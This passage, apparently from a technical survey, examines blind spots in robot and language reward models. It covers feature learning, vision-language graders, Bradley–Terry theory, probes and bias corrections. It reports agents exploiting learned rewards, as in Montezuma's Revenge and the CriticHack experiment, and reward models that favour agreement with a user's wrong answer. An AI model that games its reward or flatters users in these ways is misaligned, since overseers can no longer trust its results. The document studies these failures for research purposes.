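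Suppose height is the only feature and $k=3$. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with 10 units of force and accidentally pushes it down with 1 unit. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so $\hat\beta=3/(2(101-1))=0.015$. If the owner had wanted the arm lower and pushed 10 units down and 1 sideways, $\hat\beta$ would be $3/(2(101-100))=1.5$, a hundred times higher.

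The formula's weakness is that its result depends on how hard the person pushes. A sideways push with a tenth of the force, 1 unit sideways and 0.1 down, also gives 1.5, so a fixed threshold would misclassify a gentle push away from the laptop as a deliberate push downwards. Repeating the push makes the estimate more precise but doesn't solve this problem. If the owner makes the strong sideways push ten times, the pooled estimate stays at 0.015 while its standard error falls from about 82% of that value to 26%.

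Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The researchers recomputed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot knew only some of these features. It was close to zero when the robot lacked the feature the person meant to change and significantly higher on average when the robot had it, though the values for known features varied widely because some people pushed less efficiently than others. Pushes meant to change an unknown feature also noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach. The proposed robot learns less from a push that is less likely to be about a feature it knows.

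Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* and acknowledged a more basic limit. A robot that can express many different rewards can usually find one that roughly explains any single input, and it will treat the remaining mismatch as noise. It needs a lot of varied input to detect that no single reward explains everything. This limit matters for deep networks because a reward network that takes raw images as input can fit almost any single push, so a high $\hat\beta$ is weak evidence that the network represents laptops.

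### Teaching the missing feature

A low $\hat\beta$ shows that something is missing but not what. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot responds to a low value by asking the person for *feature traces*. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

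The person gives no numbers, only an order. For two states $s$ and $s'$ on a trace, a small network $\phi$ learns to predict which came first:

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 such pairs. The training also treats the feature as equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the list and uses the original push to set its weight.

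The experiments covered three tasks with a real robot arm, each with one feature missing. The baseline learned a reward network from full demonstrations and had access to the same known features. Feature traces gave a reward closer to the true one than the baseline did at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states. A robot has to learn only the missing feature from a trace, whereas from a demonstration it must also learn how to trade that feature off against everything else.

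Twelve people then gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. The features learned from their traces were somewhat worse than those learned from an expert's but far better than chance, and the resulting rewards still beat the baseline, which had expert demonstrations from the real arm. All 12 had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people who push a robot in annoyance could identify and teach the feature that prompted the push.

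The network learned from raw state, which was either 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, or the orientation of the hand. The researchers supplied only one of these at a time because the network picked up accidental correlations when given both. Someone who chooses between position and orientation has already partly described the missing feature. The researchers left learning from images for future work.

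### Missing features and features that stayed behind

A robot can also have a laptop feature that fails when the laptop moves. The network learned the feature while the objects were all in one arrangement, so it may have learned to avoid a place rather than the laptop. After the move, the reward scores a path over the laptop the same as a path around it, even though the laptop's position is in the input. The person's push then gives a low $\hat\beta$, just as it would if the robot had no laptop feature. A robot that asks for a new feature every time $\hat\beta$ is low will collect duplicates, which can lead to more accidental correlations.

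In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), the robot separates the two cases by shifting its original path and the corrected path to where the laptop used to be, then recomputing $\hat\beta$ for each feature. If a feature explains the push there, it belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves the feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, the feature is missing and the robot asks for traces.

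In one example, the robot has one feature learned around a laptop and another around a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features are zero on both paths. After the shift, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 on the original path to 18.6 on the corrected one. The smallest push that would produce this change matches the person's actual push, so $\hat\beta$ is large. The vase feature remains zero on both paths, which would have required no push, so $\hat\beta$ is small.

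Lourenço and colleagues demonstrate the procedure only on a simulated arm, without a user study or a comparison with another method. The procedure assumes that each push concerns one feature and that the robot knows which objects have moved, or can try each possibility. It also addresses only one cause of badly learned features. They leave another cause, too little training data, for future work.

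### Asking about neglected features

Demonstrations can leave a gap even when the robot has all the right features. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, and the robot can't tell whether they were indifferent to the laptop or just busy. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own $\beta_i$, which measures how much attention the person paid to it:

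$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstration. The probability depends only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, so a person who doesn't care ($\theta_i=0$) produces the same data as one who doesn't attend ($\beta_i=0$).

The method, ASQ, looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with its variance in two sets of simulated demonstrations, one that optimised the feature and one that did not, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. The robot then names these in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named features more weight and the others less.

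In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and it could ask for up to five more. ASQ generally recovered the reward better than asking about random features did, and nearly as well as a version that was given the neglected features. When four irrelevant objects were added to the scene, GPT-5.2 first removed them from the list, and ASQ kept its advantage.

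Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The table shows how much three extra demonstrations changed the learned reward's performance, as a share of the full range of rewards.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Acted out its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The wording seems to matter less than these numbers suggest. When the researchers ignored which feature the robot had named and weighted all the demonstrations equally, performance after naming also fell, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the learning algorithm which feature the new demonstrations were about. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it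 had neglected, so seeing a fault in its behaviour wasn't enough to identify the cause.

Because the robot always named the right feature, this study didn't test the detection step. ASQ also needs a list of candidate features. If "distance to the laptop" is not on the list, the robot can't measure variance for that feature or ask about it.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push may also move the arm away from a cup beside the laptop and change the arm's posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead changes the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed. If the person moves only the laptop until the path becomes acceptable, the cup and the posture can't explain the change. Changing only the superko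 rule in Go isolates a cause in the same way.

Ngui and colleagues' system, FERRET, learns from traces in which either the arm or an object moves. One version, the *relational* model, receives the hand's position relative to each object and the object's type and attributes. Two other versions use a graph network that works out the relations itself. They compared all three versions with the 2021 feature-trace method.

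When trained on movements of the arm, every method learned to avoid a lone laptop. With a cup beside the laptop, none of them learned from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop was moved instead, the relational model learned this, but the graph models learned to avoid too wide an area and the 2021 method failed. In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when its cup was open. The 2021 method receives no information about whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature in both cases. The graph models correctly learned almost no preference when the cup was closed, but this test used movements of the arm rather than the scene.

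The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the results don't show whether people would find this way of teaching natural. They also entered the object types and attributes by hand. All five methods for learning from human input need something of this kind:

| Method | What someone must supply in advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pushes | A list of features | 12 people, real arm |
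| Feature traces | Joint and object positions, or hand orientation | Expert with a real arm, 12 people in a simulator |
| Shifted paths | Learned features and object positions | Simulated arm |
| Variation across demonstrations | A list of candidate features | Simulation, 12 people with a real arm |
| Scene edits | Object positions, types and attributes | Traces made by the researchers |

Feature traces and scene edits come closest to removing the need for a feature list, because the network learns the missing feature. But no network in these experiments learned a missing feature from camera images.

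### Embedding similarity as a reward

A vision-language model can supply a reward from images without a feature list. With CLIP, for example, a program can embed the goal text $\ell$ and the agent's recent images $\tau_t$ and use their similarity as the reward:

$$r_t=\cos\big(\phi_{\text{image}}(\tau_t),\ \phi_{\text{text}}(\ell)\big).$$

The danger is a *false positive*, a high reward for behaviour that doesn't meet the goal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The sentences share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close despite their very different outcomes. Similarity can also be high when the agent has done only half the task, or both halves in the wrong order, such as maintaining a machine before turning it off. Image embeddings can have the same problem if the two images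 form a CLIP-blind pair.

Even a small error of this kind can change what an agent learns. Suppose the red pill gives a reward of 1, the blue pill gives 0.98, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the red pill is ten steps away and the blue pill is five, the red pill is worth $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$ and the blue pill $0.98\times 0.99^{5}\approx 0.93$. The agent takes the blue pill, even though the reward model correctly ranks the red pill higher.

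Huang and colleagues tested such rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in a maze task with a sequence of goals. They spoiled matching pairs of recordings and instructions by reversing the recording, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting one task out. The reward models still gave the spoiled pairs high scores, so they failed a version of the unchanged-output test. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents exploited the reward by repeating easy moves that earned it.

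Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a separate test with artificial errors, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives, which withhold a deserved reward. Huang and colleagues' own reward function gives all-or-nothing rewards and reduces the influence of unreliable signals. It improved learning, but it addresses the consequences of a merge without changing the embeddings.

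### A closed drawer scored 5 out of 5

Newer reward models take a recording of a whole attempt and the instruction as input, and output a grade. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot to test these models. Each example has a grade from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person checked every grade.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them by cutting some recordings short and pairing others with an instruction the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Because the video is unchanged, a model can grade both versions correctly only if it compares the video with the instruction.

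They also trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665 grades. GPT-5 mini was next with 0.691, and the worst model had an error of 1.607. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, had an error of 0.906. In one attempt at "pull the drawer out", the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description, the model described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another attempt the drawer did open, but the model gave it 2 out of 5, and its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle.

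These two errors are serious, but they are not evidence of a merge, because the model gave the closed drawer and the open drawer very different grades, though in the wrong order. Its descriptions suggest that it filled in a typical sequence of events in the first case and missed the end of the sequence in the second. In a third error, which looks more like a merge, the model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it.

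Lee and colleagues' training of their own models provides some evidence about where information gets lost. They started from the general model Qwen3-VL, froze its vision encoder and trained only the later layers, which is close to training a new head on a frozen encoder. The 8-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.892 to 0.665. This suggests that the encoder's output already contained useful information that the original model didn't use, although some of the gain may come from learning how the grading scale works.

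When the smaller model was trained without the invented failures, its error across the benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The error stayed at about 0.80 on RoboArena, the part made of real policies' attempts, because the training data still included real failures from that source. A reward model apparently learns to recognise the kinds of failure in its training data and may miss others.

Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each figure.

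| Source of reward | Average error on recordings | Monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

In this work, more accurate reward models led to better robot performance, and in a simulated comparison the correlation between accuracy and final performance was 0.83. A reward model with a low average error can still have a blind spot, because it may grade most attempts accurately but consistently miss one kind of mistake.

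### Drops, wrong destinations and model size

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and includes a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots controlled by learned policies. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. A good reward model should lower its score when the robot loses progress, so the researchers checked how often 27 evaluators did so.

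None of the models reliably detected lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 score, 0.366. It caught 24% of the losses, and 74% of the losses it reported were real.

General vision-language models were much better at detecting that a robot had dropped an object than that it had put one in the wrong place. Their scores fell far more often after a drop than they did overall, but hardly more often after a wrong placement. Specialised reward models did better on wrong placements, though each still missed at least half of them. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the destination is checked against the instruction. A model that doesn't make this check would treat a cup on the wrong plate the same as a cup on the right one.

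A common measure of reward models misses this problem because it checks whether the score rises over the course of a successful recording. A score based only on elapsed time, ignoring the video, would get a perfect result. The smaller RoboReward model did well on this measure but caught only 4% of the losses, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes. It was designed to grade finished attempts, and it does that well. Complete successes were about twice as common among the tenth of attempts it graded highest as among attempts overall.

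Larger versions of two specialised models were not much better at noticing lost progress. RynnValue, which predicts the time left until completion, had an F1 score of 0.235 with 4 billion parameters and 0.236 with 8 billion. VLAC scored 0.171 with 2 billion and 0.169 with 8 billion. These size ranges are narrow, and the result may not hold for the strongest models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.122 when it saw the frames in order, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.354. Size also helped with final grades in the RoboReward benchmark, where Qwen2.5-VL's error fell from 1.607 with 3 billion parameters to 0.991 with 72 billion.

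Nearly every evaluator did worse when the camera view hid the decisive part of the scene, and none could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. The five evaluators that accept several cameras as separate inputs all did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good view alone.

Errors in a learned reward matter more once a policy trains on it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. Errors that are rare in recorded runs may become common because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

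An auditor can test whether a reward model can tell the right destination from a wrong one by keeping the recording and changing only the destination in the instruction. If the recording clearly shows a cup on the red plate, "put the cup on the red plate" should score much higher than "put the cup on the blue plate". Equal scores would reveal a blind spot that the camera didn't cause. The frozen-encoder test could then show whether the encoder had kept the difference between the two destinations.

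## Reward models for language: theory, probes and edited responses

A reward model can miss a wrong date in a fluent answer, much as it can miss a wrong plate. Chatbot developers use reward models in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

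A typical reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, computes an embedding $\phi(x,y)$ with a language model, and turns it into a score $r(x,y)$ with a small head. Under the *Bradley–Terry* model, the scores predict how often people prefer $y$ to another response $y'$:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap between scores has a natural unit, unlike a distance between embeddings. A gap of 2.2 predicts that 90% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.1 predicts that 52.5% will.

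A reward model has a blind spot like an agent's when overseers reliably prefer one of two responses, but the model scores them alike or ranks them by something else, such as length. Similar scores may mean that the embedding lacks the distinction overseers make. If the model ranks the responses by length, the embedding may contain that distinction, but the reward head may give it too little weight.

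### The cost of merging two responses

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculated how much a merge worsens a reward model's predictions. They start from the *excess loss*, which is how much worse the model predicts people's choices than the true preference rates would.

Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs of responses that the embedding can't tell apart from this pair. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

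$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^{*}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,D(\bar p\,\Vert\,\tilde p_\phi)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,D\big(\tilde p_\phi\,\Vert\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty for predicting probability $q$ when the true probability is $p$:

$$D(p\Vert q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The embedding loss is the error from leaving information out of the embedding, and the agreement cost is the error from predicting the remaining preferences with one score per response.

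Suppose 90% of people prefer one of two responses that share an embedding. The model has to give both the same score, which predicts an even split. On that pair, this costs

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If only 55% of people had a preference for the first response, the cost would be 0.005 nats. A merge is therefore expensive only if people largely agree on the ranking. The loss is also an average over pairs, so rare distinctions count for little, as they do in $\mathcal V$-information.

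### A disagreement that no score can express

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, in which two thirds prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No score can fit all three majorities, because it would have to drop by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ at every step around the cycle, and the differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

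Dong and colleagues use a cycle with these preference rates to compare two embeddings. The coarse embedding merges responses 1 and 3, and the full embedding keeps all three responses separate.

With the coarse embedding, responses 1 and 3 must get the same score. Response 2 loses to response 1 two thirds of the time but beats response 3 two thirds of the time, so it beats the merged pair half the time on average. Every $\tilde p_\phi$ is therefore one half, and equal scores fit it perfectly, so all the error is in the embedding loss. Two responses drawn at random with replacement differ in six cases out of nine. Each of those cases contributes $D(2/3\,\Vert\,1/2)\approx 0.057$ nats, so the average loss is 0.038 nats.

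With the full embedding, the embedding loss is zero. But each response still wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best available scores are again equal, and the same 0.038 nats appear in the agreement cost.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, merges responses 1 and 3 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Full, keeps all three apart | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

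The richer embedding doesn't help here because people don't agree about the distinction it adds. In the 90–10 example, by contrast, it would reduce the loss on the pair by 0.37 nats.

Dong and colleagues also fitted scores to synthetic preferences and to people's judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a larger embedding contains everything in the smaller one, the added detail cannot itself raise the lowest reachable total, because a head that can assign any score can ignore it. Any increase must then come from limits on the head or from training that missed the best scores.

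The split between the two terms is harder to apply to a real language reward model. By the injectivity theorem, a decoder-only transformer almost never gives two different responses exactly the same embedding. The embedding loss is then zero, and the agreement cost contains everything else, including distinctions too faint for the head to use. A head that ignores a 90–10 distinction adds 0.37 nats to the agreement cost, the same amount that an embedding without the distinction would add to the embedding loss. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in their synthetic tests by reducing each response to a short binary code, which forces exact merges. For a deployed model, it would make more sense to replace $\tilde p_\phi$ with the best prediction that a head of limited power could make.

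### Labels from annotators who didn't notice

The decomposition measures error against people's choices. If annotators overlook a wrong date, they choose the right and wrong answers about equally often, so merging the two answers adds almost no error. The reward model can then fit its labels perfectly and still have a blind spot for wrong dates.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that an annotator picks one response over another as

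$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta^{*}.$$

$\Delta^{*}$ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how strongly that difference affects their choice, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as picking whichever response comes first. With no default tendency, a near-even split can mean that the responses are almost equally good ($\Delta^{*}$ is small) or that their difference is hard to notice ($\beta$ is small). We can estimate only the sum $\eta+\beta\Delta^{*}$ from the labels, so collecting more of them can't separate the two explanations. A robot that lacks a feature at least gets a push that its existing features don't explain, but an error that nobody notices produces no correction.

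Lower attention also increases the number of labels needed. Suppose $\eta=0$, the true difference is either $1$ or $-1$, and we want to determine which with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this requires at least 4 labels if $\beta=1$ and at least 325 if $\beta=0.1$. No number of labels is enough if $\beta=0$.

When annotators' attention varies from pair to pair, the reward model can rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, the rewards after careful thought would be 2 for response A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At one setting of the example, annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is right for every pair. But if all three comparisons are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rates. The reward model therefore puts B first, because B wins 64% of its comparisons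 and A wins 60%.

Uneven attention leaves cycles in the data, and Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average ($p=0.008$). A single score per model therefore can't fully explain the votes, although the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. Pooling people with different tastes can also produce cycles, as with the three groups above, so the result doesn't show that uneven attention was the cause.

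Information from outside the labels, such as response times, can help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about that size, because people were slower when the bars were almost equally close to the target. This might not work for long texts, because an annotator who skims past a factual error may answer as quickly as one who faces an easy choice.

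### What probes read and what the score uses

In many reward models, the head computes the reward as a weighted sum, $r=w^{\top}h+b$, where $h$ is the embedding at the last token. A probe on $h$ can therefore detect distinctions that do not affect $r$.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of such probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, a linear probe predicts existing labels from the reward model's embedding. The easy version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class between them.

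GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models tested, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model scored 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model did well on every dimension. The three-class probe for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 87.3% on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness.

These percentages depend on how common each class is. On the easy version, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, the score a probe would get by always giving the more common answer. A high score in one column may therefore mean that the probe learned nothing.

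Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. For every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and the chatbot's win rate on that dimension was above 0.8. This supports using the probes to choose between reward models. But the ten models differed mainly in their amount of training data, and more data could have improved both probe accuracy and win rates without one causing the other.

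*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two methods for finding which parts of a network produce the score. *Linear attribution* multiplies each contribution to $h$ from the network's layers by $w$. Because $h$ is the sum of these contributions, this splits the score exactly into a share per component. Patching takes a component's activity from the worse response, inserts it while the model processes the better one, and measures how much the score changes.

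The two methods disagreed when Nadaf used each to rank 64 components. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for a Skywork reward model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, a model that combines 19 objectives. For one Skywork pair, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest share of the score, at 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's block changed the score by 30 points.

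Attribution therefore can't replace an intervention, although the correlations come from only three response pairs per model. A large effect from patching the first layer also doesn't show that the model evaluates quality there, because everything later in the network depends on that layer's output and replacing it disrupts almost any distinction.

### Length, hedging and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the scores of five reward models by changing one property of a response or prompt and checking whether the models still preferred the right answer. Four were recent models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

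The length test used school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 words, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 480 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer from the two shorter ones, but it usually preferred the long correct answer to the incorrect one. Several recent models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

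| Bias | Result | Did removing one direction from the embedding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Significant in all five models, in both directions | Yes |
| Hedging ("I'm not entirely sure, but...") | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Yes |
| Position in a list of options | Preferences differed by 2–28% between positions | Yes, in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models sided with a user's wrong answer 24–63% of the time | Not without also reducing agreement with right answers |
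| Style of particular language models | Average correlation with the score of about 0.1 | The researchers class it as resistant |

For the correction, Fein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of responses with the property, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every embedding:

$$h' = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

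If the head is a weighted sum, removing $p$ from its weights and leaving the embedding alone gives exactly the same scores as this correction. So where the correction works, the error was in how the head weighted the information, and the encoder doesn't need to change. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

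Favoring agreement with the user also looks like a weighting problem. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. The network could therefore identify the right answer, but the user's suggestion changed the ranking. Removing the direction for agreement didn't solve this, because agreeing is sometimes correct and the direction also carries useful information. Training a new head on the frozen encoder would show whether the embedding still distinguishes the right answer after the user has suggested a wrong one.

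### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A corrected reward model can pass such a test and still train a worse chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a Skywork reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

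| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| ROC-AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Responses got shorter, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the chatbot became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the length penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already penalise it, so the length penalty added to an existing bias. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because the chatbot had less room to work out an answer.

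Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. It can happen whenever an unwanted property correlates with others that also affect the score. They found such a correlation in 14,375 responses to descriptions of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although flattery didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

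They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule out substitution. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the chatbot that training starts from. Every measurement on the test set is the same in all four cases, even when the true reward is included. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, makes the chatbot worse through another bias in the third, and makes it worse by overcorrecting in the fourth.

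Researchers can tell the four outcomes apart if they compare chatbots' responses after training with and without the correction, and track other biases as well as the targeted one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all of this evidence.

A re-test of one published length correction shows that pooled measurements can mislead. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the average correlation between length and score across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four recent reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

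### Generating and editing responses to find failures

Testing for a bias requires someone to suspect it first. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for errors without a list of suspected biases. REFORM starts from a pair of responses in which people prefer one to the other. The reward model fails if it scores a new version of the good response below the bad one when the new version is still good, or scores a new version of the bad response above the good one when the new version is still bad.

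To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM uses a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, the model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks among them by looking for the lowest reward-model score for the text so far, with an extra term to encourage fluency. To produce a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for the highest score. The reward model's own outputs guide the search, much as KataGo's outputs guided the search used by the opponents trained against it.

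REFORM found more good responses that the reward model misjudged than random edits or prompting a language model to vary a list of attributes. On bad responses, the simpler methods also worked. Retraining on the failures made reward models more robust on average to added length, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked whether the new responses were still good or bad, so the evaluation could miss any distinction that those models also fail to detect.

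REFORM finds responses with the wrong score but doesn't explain why the score is wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations and tests each one by editing responses. Given two responses with different scores, the explainer names a behaviour that might account for the gap. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's score. The results of these edits then serve as training data for the explainer.

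Across three reward models, 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 38–48% for the trained explainers. A pass isn't conclusive, because a rewrite that adds a friendly tone may also add length.

He and colleagues start from differences in score, so their method finds what a reward model responds to. A blind spot is a difference the model fails to respond to, so finding one requires starting from a known change in the text. An auditor can change a correct date to a wrong one, and nothing else, and check whether the score falls. The auditor can also reword the answer without changing its meaning to see how much wording affects the score. If rewording moves the score by 2 points and the wrong date moves it by 0.1, small changes in wording will usually decide which answer ranks higher.

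### Different scores for equally good answers

That sensitivity to wording is itself a fault. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles that year, but one Skywork model scores the answer "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah" at −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win, gets −18.8.

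They separate two properties of a reward model, where $u$ is the true quality of a response and $\varepsilon$ is a gap small enough to count as a tie:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{discriminative ability}&=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon\mid u(a)>u(b)\big),\\ \text{specificity}&=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon\mid u(a)=u(b)\big).\end{aligned}$$

A blind spot lowers discriminative ability, and oversensitivity lowers specificity. With $\varepsilon=3$, the Skywork model has 83.3% discriminative ability on the Wimbledon answers but only 25% specificity.

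A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each worth 1 point, and irrelevant features add or subtract less than half a point. A better answer always scores higher, so the model does perfectly on a ranking test. But two equally good answers almost never get the same score, and a chatbot can gain reward by changing only the irrelevant features. The Boxing agent that played badly once its player turned red had a similar flaw.

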